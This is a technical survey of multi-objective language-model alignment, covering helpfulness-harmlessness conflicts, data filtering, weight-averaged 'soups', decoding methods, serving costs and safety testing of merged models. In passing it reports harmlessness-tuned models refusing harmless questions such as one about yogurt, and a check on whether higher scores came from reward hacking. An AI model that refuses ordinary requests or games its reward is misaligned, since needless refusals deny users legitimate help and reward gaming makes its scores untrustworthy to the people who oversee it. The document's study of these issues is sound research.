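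By the same rule, training depends on how scores vary between answers to the same prompt, which the correlation that Tsoi and Dönmez measured doesn't capture. They took one answer per prompt, so their correlation is high if some prompts are easier than others and score well on every objective. The objectives could still conflict when answers to the same prompt are compared.

Covariances also change as the model changes. An objective can improve early in training and decline later, even if some model exists that does well on every objective. Lu and Jiang trained small Qwen models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on mathematics problems. Every established method they tried sacrificed some objective on some models, although the objectives' gradients didn't conflict by the usual definition. On Qwen3-1.7B, the same training procedure could improve all three. *GD²PO* (2026) found that conflicts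 between rewards faded quickly in some models and peaked late in others, but that helpfulness and safety stayed in conflict throughout training.

### Four sources of apparent conflict

Sometimes the objectives conflict because no answer would satisfy both. For example, no answer to a question about how to make a bomb can be both complete and harmless. Lee and colleagues used harmful questions from the safety dataset BeaverTails to measure how often their reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness ranked two of the starting model's answers in the same order. The two reward models agreed only 26% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

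The agreement was also 26% on HH-RLHF, another dialogue dataset, but some of the conflict there came from the evaluator. Models tuned mainly for harmlessness refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a different harmlessness model penalised them. A better evaluator would remove this part of the conflict even if people's preferences stayed the same. But Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found in *Understanding helpfulness and harmless tension in reward models* that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than models trained on one of them.

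Conflict can also come from the data, if a dataset offers only a choice between a helpful answer and a safe one when a single answer could be both. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software developer who asks how to get the most out of OpenAI's GPT. The dataset's preferred answer contained only practical tips. A newly generated answer gave tips and warned against producing harmful content, so a model could learn both helpfulness and safety from it.

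Finally, the conflict may lie in the weights, when one set of parameters can't absorb two training signals that separate parameters could. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) tested this on examples where the helpfulness and honesty labels disagreed:

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| DPO, one shared output layer | 0.340 | 0.073 |
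| DPO, separate output layers, combined | 0.612 | 0.353 |
| Average of two DPO models | 0.607 | 0.350 |

Training one output layer on both sets of labels badly damaged both qualities. Giving each objective its own output layer improved both, as did training two models separately and averaging them. The objectives evidently didn't have to trade off, even though the labels disagreed. *OrthAlign* (2025) instead restricts each objective's updates to directions at right angles to the other objectives' updates, and TIES resolves conflicts between trained models parameter by parameter.

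Developers can't tell from low agreement or a high conflict rate which of these sources is responsible. To find out, they have to change one thing at a time, for example by re-scoring the same answers with another evaluator or adding better answers to the data.

### Removing conflict from the data

Most recent work tries to fix the data. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that helpfulness and harmlessness preferred different answers in 54% of BeaverTails pairs. In HelpSteer, some objectives disagreed in 12% of pairs with three objectives and 18% with five. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on datasets of equal size with 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% conflicting pairs. As the share rose, the Pareto fronts fell, both for MODPO and for averages of single-objective DPO models. At 90%, the averaged models were hardly better than the starting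 model. One would expect this if the two models learned from nearly opposite labels and averaging cancelled most of what they had learned.

Less conflict also narrowed the range of trade-offs, and the DPO loss shows why. Let h be how much training has shifted the model towards the answer that the first objective prefers. If the other objective prefers the other answer, the weighted loss is

−μ₁ log σ(βh) − μ₂ log σ(−βh),

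which is lowest when βh = ln(μ₁/μ₂). With equal weights, the model learns no preference between the answers. With μ = (0.8, 0.2), it learns a moderate preference, βh = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If both objectives prefer the same answer, the loss is −log σ(βh) for every user, whatever their weights. With this loss, only the conflicting pairs can teach a model to treat users differently.

Xu and colleagues found that filtering had a similar drawback. They started with a model tuned for harmlessness and trained it for helpfulness on different parts of UltraFeedback. The harmless rate is the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to those of a common baseline.

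| Training data | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (harmlessness model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Conflicting pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Agreeing pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

The agreeing pairs improved both qualities but gave only about a fifth of the helpfulness gain from the full dataset. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because there was less data.

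To remedy this, they sample eight new answers for each prompt, score them together with the original two, and build a training pair in which one answer beats the other on every objective. Training on these pairs for both objectives at once gave a harmless rate of 96.3% and a win rate of 77.0%, compared with 56.2% and 71.1% for the original data. An average of two DPO models reached only 60.4% and 67.3%. Much of the apparent trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness was therefore avoidable, at least on these tests. However, the harmless rate doesn't measure needless refusals, because it uses only harmful requests.

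Li and colleagues also replace conflicting pairs. They use their model to draft answers at several preference weights, then to critique and revise them, and they keep the answers that the model estimates are better than both originals on every objective. On BeaverTails, outside reward models rated the new answers much more harmless but slightly less helpful than the originals preferred for helpfulness. Training on the new answers still improved the Pareto front. The small loss of helpfulness is consistent with a conflict between the objectives that rewriting can't remove.

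Other results conflict on whether to discard such pairs. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) found that DPO on a full dataset did much worse as conflict increased, and that selecting pairs prevented most of the damage. But Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, found that excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward, usually slightly, in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, even though they replaced the excluded pairs with others. They argue that a model's preference can't match both objectives' labels on a conflicting pair, so the model can learn from at least one of them.

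The training method may explain the difference. Vu and colleagues calculated a separate gradient for each objective and combined them with a technique from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) designed for opposing gradients, whereas the studies that favour filtering mostly used ordinary DPO. The conflict rate also depends greatly on which answers are compared. In Vu and colleagues' HelpSteer experiments, 58% to 80% of the selected pairs conflicted, compared with the 18% that Li and colleagues found for the same five objectives. Vu and colleagues used answers written by the model being trained, had reward models judge them, and selected pairs in a way that favours conflict.

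Replacing conflicting pairs with better answers can raise both scores, which makes it attractive to a developer who wants one compromise model. A developer who wants a range of trade-offs should keep some of the conflicting pairs, because a model trained only on pairs where the objectives agree learns little about how to answer a cautious user and a curious one differently.

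## Do averaged weights reach the front?

When objectives conflict, a range of merged models is only as good as the averaged models in it. Rewarded soups rest on the hypothesis that, for every preference, some average is as good as any model training could produce. Shi and colleagues prove that this hypothesis can fail, but how often and how badly it fails in practice has to be measured.

### A case where no average is optimal

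The theorem covers models trained with the usual KL penalty and many others. For some networks, rewards and preference weights, no average of the single-objective models is the best model for the weighted reward.

The proof uses a tiny network that picks one of three responses. The starting model gives each response a probability of 1/3. Each of the three rewards is 1 for a different response and 0 for the other two, and β = 1. The network computes a number called a logit for each response, then exponentiates and rescales the logits to get probabilities. The best model for a single reward gives the rewarded response a logit of 1 and the others 0. Shi and colleagues get the logit of 1 by multiplying two weights, both equal to 1, one leading into a hidden unit and one leading out of it. The three models, one for each reward, use different hidden units.

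Averaging shrinks both weights of model i to λᵢ, so the logit shrinks to λᵢ². A user with μ = (0, 1/3, 2/3) needs logits of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The coefficients would have to be 0, √(1/3) ≈ 0.58 and √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, which add up to 1.39 instead of 1. Raising all three logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged but would need even larger coefficients. So no average is optimal for this user, but combining the three models' predictions gives exactly the right logits.

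The loss in this example is modest. The best average, at about λ = (0, 0.3, 0.7), misses 12% of the possible gain in penalised reward over the starting model, and setting λ = μ misses 13%. The example also depends on requiring the coefficients to sum to 1. Task arithmetic doesn't require this, and it would produce the optimal model with coefficients of 0, 0.58 and 0.82.

Going outside the range of ordinary averages is also risky, though. When Shi and colleagues merged two models tuned from Alpaca-7B with coefficients of 3 and −2, the merged model only repeated one word, while combining the two models' predictions with the same coefficients still produced fluent text. Bone Soup with β = 0.6 uses these coefficients for users with the most extreme preferences, but the models it merges are trained on similar rewards and their weights are probably closer together.

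Shi and colleagues set the weights in their example by hand instead of fine-tuning the three models from a shared start, which would normally give them overlapping hidden units. The theorem therefore shows that averaging can fail, but not how often it fails in language models or how much users lose. The shrinkage is realistic, because averaging two LoRA adapters' B matrices and A matrices separately, with equal weights, keeps a quarter of each adapter's own update, plus cross terms. The cross terms restore the rest of the update if the adapters are alike, but otherwise add changes that neither adapter learned.

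### When averaging is exact

Averaging works perfectly if the models differ only in a final linear layer. Such a layer turns the network's last internal state h into logits Wᵢh, and

(Σ λᵢWᵢ)h = Σ λᵢ(Wᵢh).

Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the logits, which gives the weighted geometric mean of the models' token probabilities. When λ = μ, this is Shi and colleagues' decoding rule, but it needs only one model in memory.

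Fine-tuning usually changes earlier layers too, and the result of averaging those layers depends on how each model's weights encode its behaviour. Attention layers, for example, multiply a query matrix by a key matrix, so flipping the sign of both leaves the model's answers unchanged. Shi and colleagues did this in the last two layers of one of two T5-large models, tuned for relevance and factuality. Averaging the weights had done about as well as combining predictions before the flip, but did clearly worse afterwards. Fine-tuning is unlikely to flip signs this way, so the test mainly confirms how much averaging relies on the models starting from the same weights.

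Another of their theorems limits every method that uses only the single-objective models' behaviour, including combining their predictions. Suppose there is no KL penalty and a question has four possible answers. The first answer scores 1 on one objective and −1 on the other, and the second scores the reverse. Of the remaining two, one scores 0.5 on both objectives and the other scores 0 on both. A user who weights the objectives equally wants the answer that scores 0.5. But one model always gives the first answer and the other always gives the second, so their behaviour doesn't show which of the remaining answers is better. A KL penalty avoids this by making each model keep some probability on every answer, though with a very weak penalty that probability may be too small to help.

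### Averages that score below their ingredients

Shi and colleagues also report measured failures. They tuned three copies of Mistral-7B with DPO, for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and deliberately stopped the training early. They then combined the models with equal weights:

| Model | Helpfulness | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for helpfulness | 66.7 | 40.8 | 44.4 |
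| Tuned for complexity | 65.5 | 41.0 | 44.9 |
| Tuned for verbosity | 63.1 | 40.5 | 44.9 |
| Average of weights | 65.9 | 39.5 | 41.9 |
| Combined predictions | 67.3 | 41.3 | 45.6 |

The averaged model scored lower on complexity and verbosity than all three of the models it was made from, so it fails the condition for linear mode connectivity. The same happened with the other three penalties tested. Combining the three models' predictions beat each individual model on all three objectives here, so the averaged model fell well short of what the same models could provide.

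Both methods did worse in their test on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour with LLaMA-2-7B. With equal weights, combining predictions had a weighted score of 0.44 and averaging had 0.39, which is the source of the reported 12.8% improvement. But picking one of the three original models at random would have scored 0.41 on average, and the humour model alone scored 0.66. For each of the ten mixed preferences they tested, one of the single-objective models had a higher weighted score than either method. On the scores alone, neither method reached the front. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the theory is about maximising reward minus a penalty for drifting, and the single-objective models may have drifted further. Combining predictions beat averaging for seven of the ten preferences. Averaging did better for the other three, which all put at least 40% of the weight on helpfulness.

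### Seven methods on one base model

Xie and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Merge and Guide*, testing seven approaches on LLaMA-2-7B. Each cell gives the hypervolume, then the controllability score. The last row shows the guided variant with the largest hypervolume for each pair.

| Method | Preferences tested | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithfulness and summary quality |
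|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 11 | 6.05 / 1.00 | 8.54 / 1.00 | 2.05 / 0.91 |
| Bone Soup | 11 | 6.87 / 0.96 | 9.46 / 0.98 | 2.56 / 0.96 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 11 | 6.22 / 1.00 | 8.22 / 1.00 | 2.02 / 0.98 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 11 | 1.99 / 0.69 | 3.52 / 0.75 | 2.65 / 0.84 |
| MODPO | 5 | 4.74 / 1.00 | 6.79 / 0.80 | 1.98 / 0.60 |
| Direct training (MORLHF) | 6 | 5.84 / 0.93 | 8.39 / 1.00 | 2.03 / 0.93 |
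| Merge-and-Guide, best variant | 11 | 7.18 / 1.00 | 10.95 / 0.96 | 2.72 / 0.98 |

Rewarded soups appear to beat direct training on all three pairs, but the two methods almost certainly didn't have the same number of models, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence that averages reach the front. Xie and colleagues mention a fixed set of ten preferences, but the controllability scores, which are shares of pairs of preferences, imply other numbers. A score of 0.982 is 54 pairs out of 55, which requires eleven preferences. Direct training's 0.933 is 14 out of 15, which fits six, and MODPO's 0.8 and 0.6 fit five. Direct training therefore had only five or six non-dominated models because only six existed, whereas rewarded soups had up to eleven.

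Sampling more points from the same front can raise the measured hypervolume. On a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), six evenly spaced models have a hypervolume of 0.40 measured from (0, 0), and eleven have 0.45, which is 12.5% more. A more distant reference point shrinks this percentage. The rewarded soup's leads over direct training are only 4%, 2% and 1%, so they could easily come from the extra points.

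The inner products don't settle the question either. On the two assistant pairs, the rewarded soup's inner product is 1.9 times that of direct training, close to the ratio of eleven preferences to six. This suggests that Xie and colleagues summed the scores over preferences instead of averaging them.

Bone Soup's leads over direct training are larger, at 18%, 13% and 26%, and extra points probably can't fully explain them. But Bone Soup's ingredients are themselves directly trained models, with reward mixes such as 60% and 40%. If the training settings were the same, its advantage must come from what happens after training, and the obvious candidate is the final step, which pushes each merge further from the starting model. Direct training may have stopped too early or had too strong a penalty. In that case, a merge could beat it without being on the front.

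The comparison between the two kinds of soup is more reliable, since both had eleven preferences and needed the same number of full training runs. Bone Soup had the larger hypervolume on every pair. Lee and colleagues found the same order on similar pairs with the same base model, even without Bone Soup's final push. At least in these experiments, averaging single-objective models gives worse trade-offs than other methods can reach with about the same amount of training.

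Other rankings are less consistent across studies. Shi and colleagues found that combining predictions beat averaging weights on these pairs. Xie and colleagues used the same base model, datasets and reward models, but found that combining predictions won only on helpfulness and harmlessness, by 3%, and lost slightly on the other two pairs. Differences this small seem to depend on how the single-objective models were trained.

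Rewards-in-Context did far worse than the rewarded soup on both assistant pairs and far better on summaries, and Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern. On summaries, it also surpassed Bone Soup in *Merge and Guide*, but not in Lee and colleagues' tests. Xie and colleagues note in *Bone Soups* that the Rewards-in-Context front on summaries lies in a very different region from those of the merging and decoding methods, so a larger hypervolume doesn't mean it would suit the same users.

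### Averaging weights against averaging outputs

The guided variants include a cleaner test of averaging, though it applies to the value models that steer the text, not the language models. Xie and colleagues steered the same merged language models in two ways: with several value models whose outputs they averaged, and with one value model made by averaging weights.

Averaged weights were a good substitute for averaged outputs in most cases, but not all. For value models trained to predict rewards, averaging the weights lowered hypervolume by 1.9% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 7.9% on helpfulness and humour, and 3.1% on summaries. The 7.9% loss is about half of what guidance had added to Bone Soup on that pair. For implicit value models, which compare a tuned model with its starting model, plain weight averaging changed hypervolume by between −1.3% and +1.5%.

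Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether higher scores came only from exploiting the reward models. GPT-4 compared answers from a rewarded soup, and from a guided variant with averaged value models, against those of the supervised starting model. It judged each objective separately on the two assistant pairs. The guided variant had the better front on both, although its win rates didn't always move in the requested direction. This makes it less likely that its lead is only reward hacking. But GPT-4 didn't judge Bone Soup, decoding or direct training, so the check doesn't show whether averages match direct training.

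### Averaging neighbours instead of extremes

Tsoi and Dönmez tested how well a developer can fill the gaps between existing models. They tuned Alpaca-7B with MODPO for helpfulness and harmlessness at six weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For a target weight halfway between two of these, such as 0.3, they averaged the two neighbouring adapters equally and compared the merge with a model trained directly at the target. They also tried the nearest existing model, either from the six or from a smaller set trained at 0, 0.5 and 1.

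The average absolute difference from the directly trained model, measured on a helpfulness reward and a harm cost, was 1.14 for merging, 1.69 for the nearest of six models and 2.40 for the nearest of three. Five of ten comparisons detected no difference between the merge and the directly trained model, against two of ten for the nearest of six. Merging's lead over the nearest of six comes partly from a tie-breaking rule. Every target was equally far from its two neighbouring models, and the rule always picked the lower one. Always picking the upper one would have given 1.44 instead of 1.69.

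A small difference from the directly trained model is desirable only if that model is good. The table shows helpfulness (higher is better), then harm (lower is better). The last column is the average of the two neighbours' scores, which is the expected result of choosing between them at random.

| Weight on helpfulness | Trained directly | Merge of neighbours | Coin toss between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
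| 0.1 | −0.22 / 2.53 | −0.90 / −0.29 | −0.63 / −0.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 / 5.54 | 1.41 / 4.37 | 1.71 / 3.96 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 / 7.94 | 3.51 / 8.09 | 3.45 / 7.84 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 / 10.58 | 5.09 / 10.86 | 5.14 / 10.81 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 / 11.97 | 6.81 / 12.42 | 7.14 / 12.48 |

At 0.3, the merge dominates the directly trained model, and at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, one of the neighbours does. At 0.9, the merge differs from the directly trained model mostly in being much more helpful, yet the measure penalises this difference. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, and these irregular results suggest that chance differences between runs are about as large as the effects they wanted to measure.

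Averaging the weights fills the gaps about as well as tossing a coin to choose between the neighbours. At 0.3 and 0.7 the coin toss is slightly better on both scores. Over the four targets in the published averages, its difference from direct training would be 1.23, barely more than the merge's 1.14. Readers may still prefer the merge if its individual answers are more balanced, but average scores can't show whether they are.

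These results also don't carry over to rewarded soups, which average the two extremes. If the weights move in proportion to the preference, neighbours are a fifth as far apart as the extremes. The worst possible damage at the midpoint grows with the square of the distance, so it would be 25 times smaller. Most of the neighbours have also trained on both objectives, like Bone Soup's ingredients, and a chain of six models can follow a curved set of best models that a single straight line would miss. Neighbours also have similar scores, so a merge that scores anywhere between them can't be far from either. However, merging neighbours requires six training runs instead of two. Tsoi and Dönmez already had the models trained at 0 and 1, so they could have tested a rewarded soup by averaging those two, with no further training.

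### An experiment that would settle it

For a decisive test, researchers would train direct and single-objective models from the same start, with the same algorithm and several random seeds. They would need a direct model at each of the eleven usual preferences, which is feasible at this scale, since Lee and colleagues trained that many. They should also tune the learning rate and the penalty for direct training.

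For each preference, the researchers would search for the best coefficients on validation prompts, then compare that merge with the direct model on new prompts. Also testing the merge with λ = μ would show how much of the loss comes from choosing the wrong average and how much no average can avoid. Both methods should have the same number of models, and the report should include how far each model drifted from its starting point, so that a merge doesn't win just by moving further. People, or reward models not used in training, should judge the answers.

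Weighted rewards may not find every point on the front, so some of the direct models should be trained differently. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. In the opening example, maximising helpfulness while keeping harmlessness at 0.4 or above selects the middling model.

The experiment should also cover pairs of objectives that conflict to different degrees, since the theory predicts larger losses when the rewards are steep in different directions. If the best merge falls behind direct training by more than the variation between seeds, and the gap grows with conflict, then averaging single-objective models works worst when objectives conflict strongly, which is when a range of trade-offs is worth offering.

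## What one model and many models cost to train, serve and check

Averaging weights saves training, and a developer might accept slightly worse trade-offs from it if it cost much less than the alternatives. But a developer who offers a range of trade-offs also has to test the different models before release and run them at the same time for different users.

### Three objectives and fifty preferences

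Suppose a developer starts from LLaMA-2-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and wants to balance helpfulness, harmlessness and humour for users with 50 different sets of preference weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 64, the rank Xie and colleagues used for this model, adds about 0.16 billion parameters if it covers every linear layer. The costs would be:

| Approach | Training runs | Billions of parameters stored, full fine-tuning | Billions stored, LoRA | Forward passes per token | Settings to test |
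|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise model | 1 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewarded soup | 3 | 20 | 7.2 | 1 | 50 |
| Direct training at each preference | 50 | 337 | 14.7 | 1 | 50 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 3 | 20 | 7.2 | 3 | 50 |
| Preference-conditioned model | 1 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 1 | 50 |

The compromise model here is trained jointly. Making one by merging three single-objective models would take three training runs. The table excludes the reward models and any supervised training that the approaches share.

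Li, Du and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, but they count no training runs for soups or multi-objective decoding because they assume the single-objective models already exist. A developer who can't download suitable models has to train them.

With full fine-tuning, the directly trained models take up 17 times as much storage as a soup's ingredients. With adapters they take up only twice as much, so the soup's main saving is in training. A more efficient training method reduces that saving but doesn't eliminate it. If MODPO needs a third of the computation of reinforcement learning, as Zhou and colleagues reported, 50 MODPO runs use about as much computation as 17 reinforcement learning runs, while the soup needs only three.

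A model soup saves storage only if the developer keeps the component models and merges them on request. Chen and Kwok point out that storing a finished merge for each preference takes more space than storing the task vectors whenever there are more preferences than tasks. Storing fifty finished merges would require the same 337 billion parameters as direct training.

The preference-conditioned model may take longer to train than an ordinary model because its training has to cover many preferences, although it appears to require the fewest resources overall. Li and colleagues count more than one training run for Rewards-in-Context. They also note that preference-conditioned models need retraining when the developer adds an objective.

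Multi-objective decoding instead adds work at run time. For three objectives on Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues measured an inference load about 3.1 times that of a single model. With three objectives, Merge-and-Guide needs four forward passes per token if the value models are separate and two if they are merged. Its implicit version needs seven passes with separate value models and three with a merged one. Each explicit value model also took about 22 GPU-hours to train. Xie and colleagues raised hypervolume on summaries by a further 9.6% by exploring several continuations at once, but this nearly doubled the running time.

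### Running different merges side by side

To write a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory. If several users share the same weights, it can read them once and write a token for each user, which is called batching. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured its effect on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Energy use fell from 994 millijoules per token with one user to 347 with 16 served together. Each user's wait between tokens rose from 2.15 to 6.35 milliseconds, but the GPU wrote about five times as many tokens per second in total. Manohararajah and Thangarasa are promoting a rival chip and didn't tune the GPU's serving software, so a well-tuned system might do better with either one user or 16.

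Sixteen users with sixteen different sets of merged weights can't share the reading in this way. If the GPU served them in turn, each would wait about 16 × 2.15 = 34 milliseconds between tokens, and every token would use the full 994 millijoules. A soup that takes little compute to train could therefore take a lot of time and energy to run.

Adapters remove most of this cost. For a user with merging coefficients λ, a layer computes

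W₀x + Σ λᵢBᵢ(Aᵢx),

where x is the layer's input and each Bᵢ includes the adapter's scaling constant. The original weights W₀ and the three adapters are the same for everyone. The GPU can compute W₀x and the three adapter outputs for the whole batch, then add them in each user's own proportions. The adapters add about 7% to the computation, and the result is the same as averaging the full weights. Li and colleagues use this formula in their own system. They also convert fully fine-tuned models into adapters by keeping the strongest directions of each task vector, so a developer needn't have trained with LoRA.

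Fifty directly trained adapters can share W₀ too, but together they hold 8 billion parameters, more than the model itself. A batch with many different preferences would therefore require reading many more parameters. TIES merges don't fit the formula because TIES chooses a sign for each parameter, so the result isn't a weighted sum of the adapters.

*Compress then Merge* (2026) cites work on serving thousands of adapters with little overhead. It proposes merging adapters into one to save storage and serving costs, but warns that merging makes it harder to trace a model's behaviour to particular data or adapter providers, and so harder to audit the model's safety.

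### Testing merges that nobody has run

A developer who offers models for fifty different preferences needs to run fifty rounds of testing, however the models are made. If the trade-off can be set anywhere on a continuous range, there are more settings than anyone can test. The risk from the untested settings depends on how smoothly safety changes between the tested ones.

A few tests would be enough if every merge lay inside a safety basin, an idea introduced in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). *AsFT* (2025) defines this basin as a region around a model's weights in which random changes, up to a certain size, keep the rate of harmful responses below a threshold. But the direction from one fine-tuned model to another isn't random, since moving along it is meant to change the model's behaviour.

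Hu and colleagues, who merged base models with their instruct versions to restore calibration, published safety scores along the whole line. These are some of their ToxiGen scores, where higher is safer:

| Instruct model's share | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.2 | 43.3 | 45.9 | 54.6 | 58.1 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.3 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.0 | 58.1 | 82.8 |

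About two-thirds of the loss for Gemma, and all of it for Qwen, happens between the instruct model and the nearest merge. Most merges scored higher than both originals on a test of hazardous knowledge, by up to 2.4 points for Gemma and 1.7 for Qwen. This may only reflect better general knowledge, since the merges also did better on MMLU-Pro.

How closely the tests must be spaced depends on how fast the safety score can change with λ. If it changes by at most L points per unit of λ, then between two tested settings a distance h apart, it could fall as far as Lh/2 below the average of the two tested scores. Gemma's score changes by 28.2 points over the last tenth of the line, so L is at least 282, and tests spaced 0.1 apart could miss a drop of 14 points. Reducing that to one point requires steps of about 0.007, which means 142 tests for a merge of two models and about 10,000 for a merge of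 three. Even that may be too few tests, because the score could fall more steeply within that tenth than it does on average.

The base models in these merges had no safety tuning, so one might expect better results from merging two models that both do. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested this with Gemma-3-1B. They trained one copy to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on four levels, and another to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They then merged the two with equal coefficients:

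| Model | Grades harm correctly | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The linear merge kept 92% of the refusal rate but only 16% of the grading accuracy. Random grades would be right about a quarter of the time, so the merged models had probably stopped grading most requests. A developer who tested only refusals would have missed this.

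The two task vectors were nearly at right angles, so they didn't oppose each other, but the refusal model's vector was four to five times as long in every layer. Choudhary and colleagues suspected that the refusal model's vector was longer because that model had trained on 262,000 examples and the grading model on only 9,000. When they cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, the linear merge still graded only 10.5% of requests correctly. They tried only equal coefficients, so another ratio might preserve more of both abilities.

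The starting model also affects a merge's safety. For *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merges, varying the starting model, the added skill, the merging method and the coefficient. They gave each merge 400 harmful requests and counted a response as harmful only if two automated judges agreed. Before merging, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 17% of requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 20%. Adding a mathematics skill lowered these rates at every coefficient, to as little as 7% and 9%, although most of this improvement came from the judges' mistakes on copyright requests. Mistral-7B started at 48%, and the same skill raised its rate to more than 50%. Results from the four merging methods differed by at most 3.5 points, so the choice of models mattered much more than the method.

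Good results on these fixed requests didn't predict how well a merge would do in harder tests. Ma and colleagues also report each merge's capability next to its safety, because a badly damaged model may look safe only because it refuses everything. Song and Zheng recommend combining benchmarks with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures.

Merging can also make a model safer. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning recovered much of the safety lost in fine-tuning. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which merges only selected layers, found that linear merging and a linear version of DARE had similar effects on safety. TIES improved safety in one experiment but increased harmful responses in some others.

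Developers should also test the components they merge. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), merging four sound adapters one after another lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 10.5 points. When one of the four was defective, accuracy fell by 21.7 points.

A developer can avoid releasing untested merges by offering a short list of settings and testing every one, but this weakens the case for a soup. With three objectives, a soup needs three training runs. The same number of runs could train a separate model for each of three settings, without relying on averaging. The soup's remaining advantage is that the developer can compare many candidates before choosing the three.

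### Who sets the balance

Some deployed products already give users a little control. Besides Bing's three modes, Xie and colleagues mention Google's Gemini, whose programming interface lets developers limit how many tokens a reasoning model uses to reason before it answers, trading depth for speed and lower cost. Users can't tell from either control how the provider built the models, and neither lets them choose how much harmlessness to give up.

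Tsoi and Dönmez work on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values. They favour models that users can steer, because a single averaged preference hides disagreement. But they warn that users who can adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness could make a model's answers less safe.

The case for fixing some objectives depends on who bears the cost. Someone who asks for short answers lives with the result. Someone who turns down harmlessness may get an answer that helps them hurt other people, who had no say in the setting. A developer could therefore fix a minimum harmlessness score c and let users set the balance of everything else:

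maximise Σ μₖRₖ over the other objectives, subject to R_harmlessness ≥ c.

The limit has to apply to measured behaviour, not to the merging coefficients. In the Gemma-3-1B experiment, equal coefficients preserved most of one ability and little of the other, so a rule that gives the harmlessness model half the weight would guarantee little about how harmless the merged model is. Rare but severe failures can also go unnoticed in an average score, so they may need a separate limit.

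Fixed limits also have drawbacks. A nurse asking about two medicines may need to know doses that a limit designed for the public would block. A provider could set different limits for a hospital and a public chatbot, but would then have to decide who qualifies for each. Someone also has to choose c, and with it a definition of harm that many users may not share. Tsoi and Dönmez treat the choice of which trade-offs to offer as a governance question and would leave it to the people affected.
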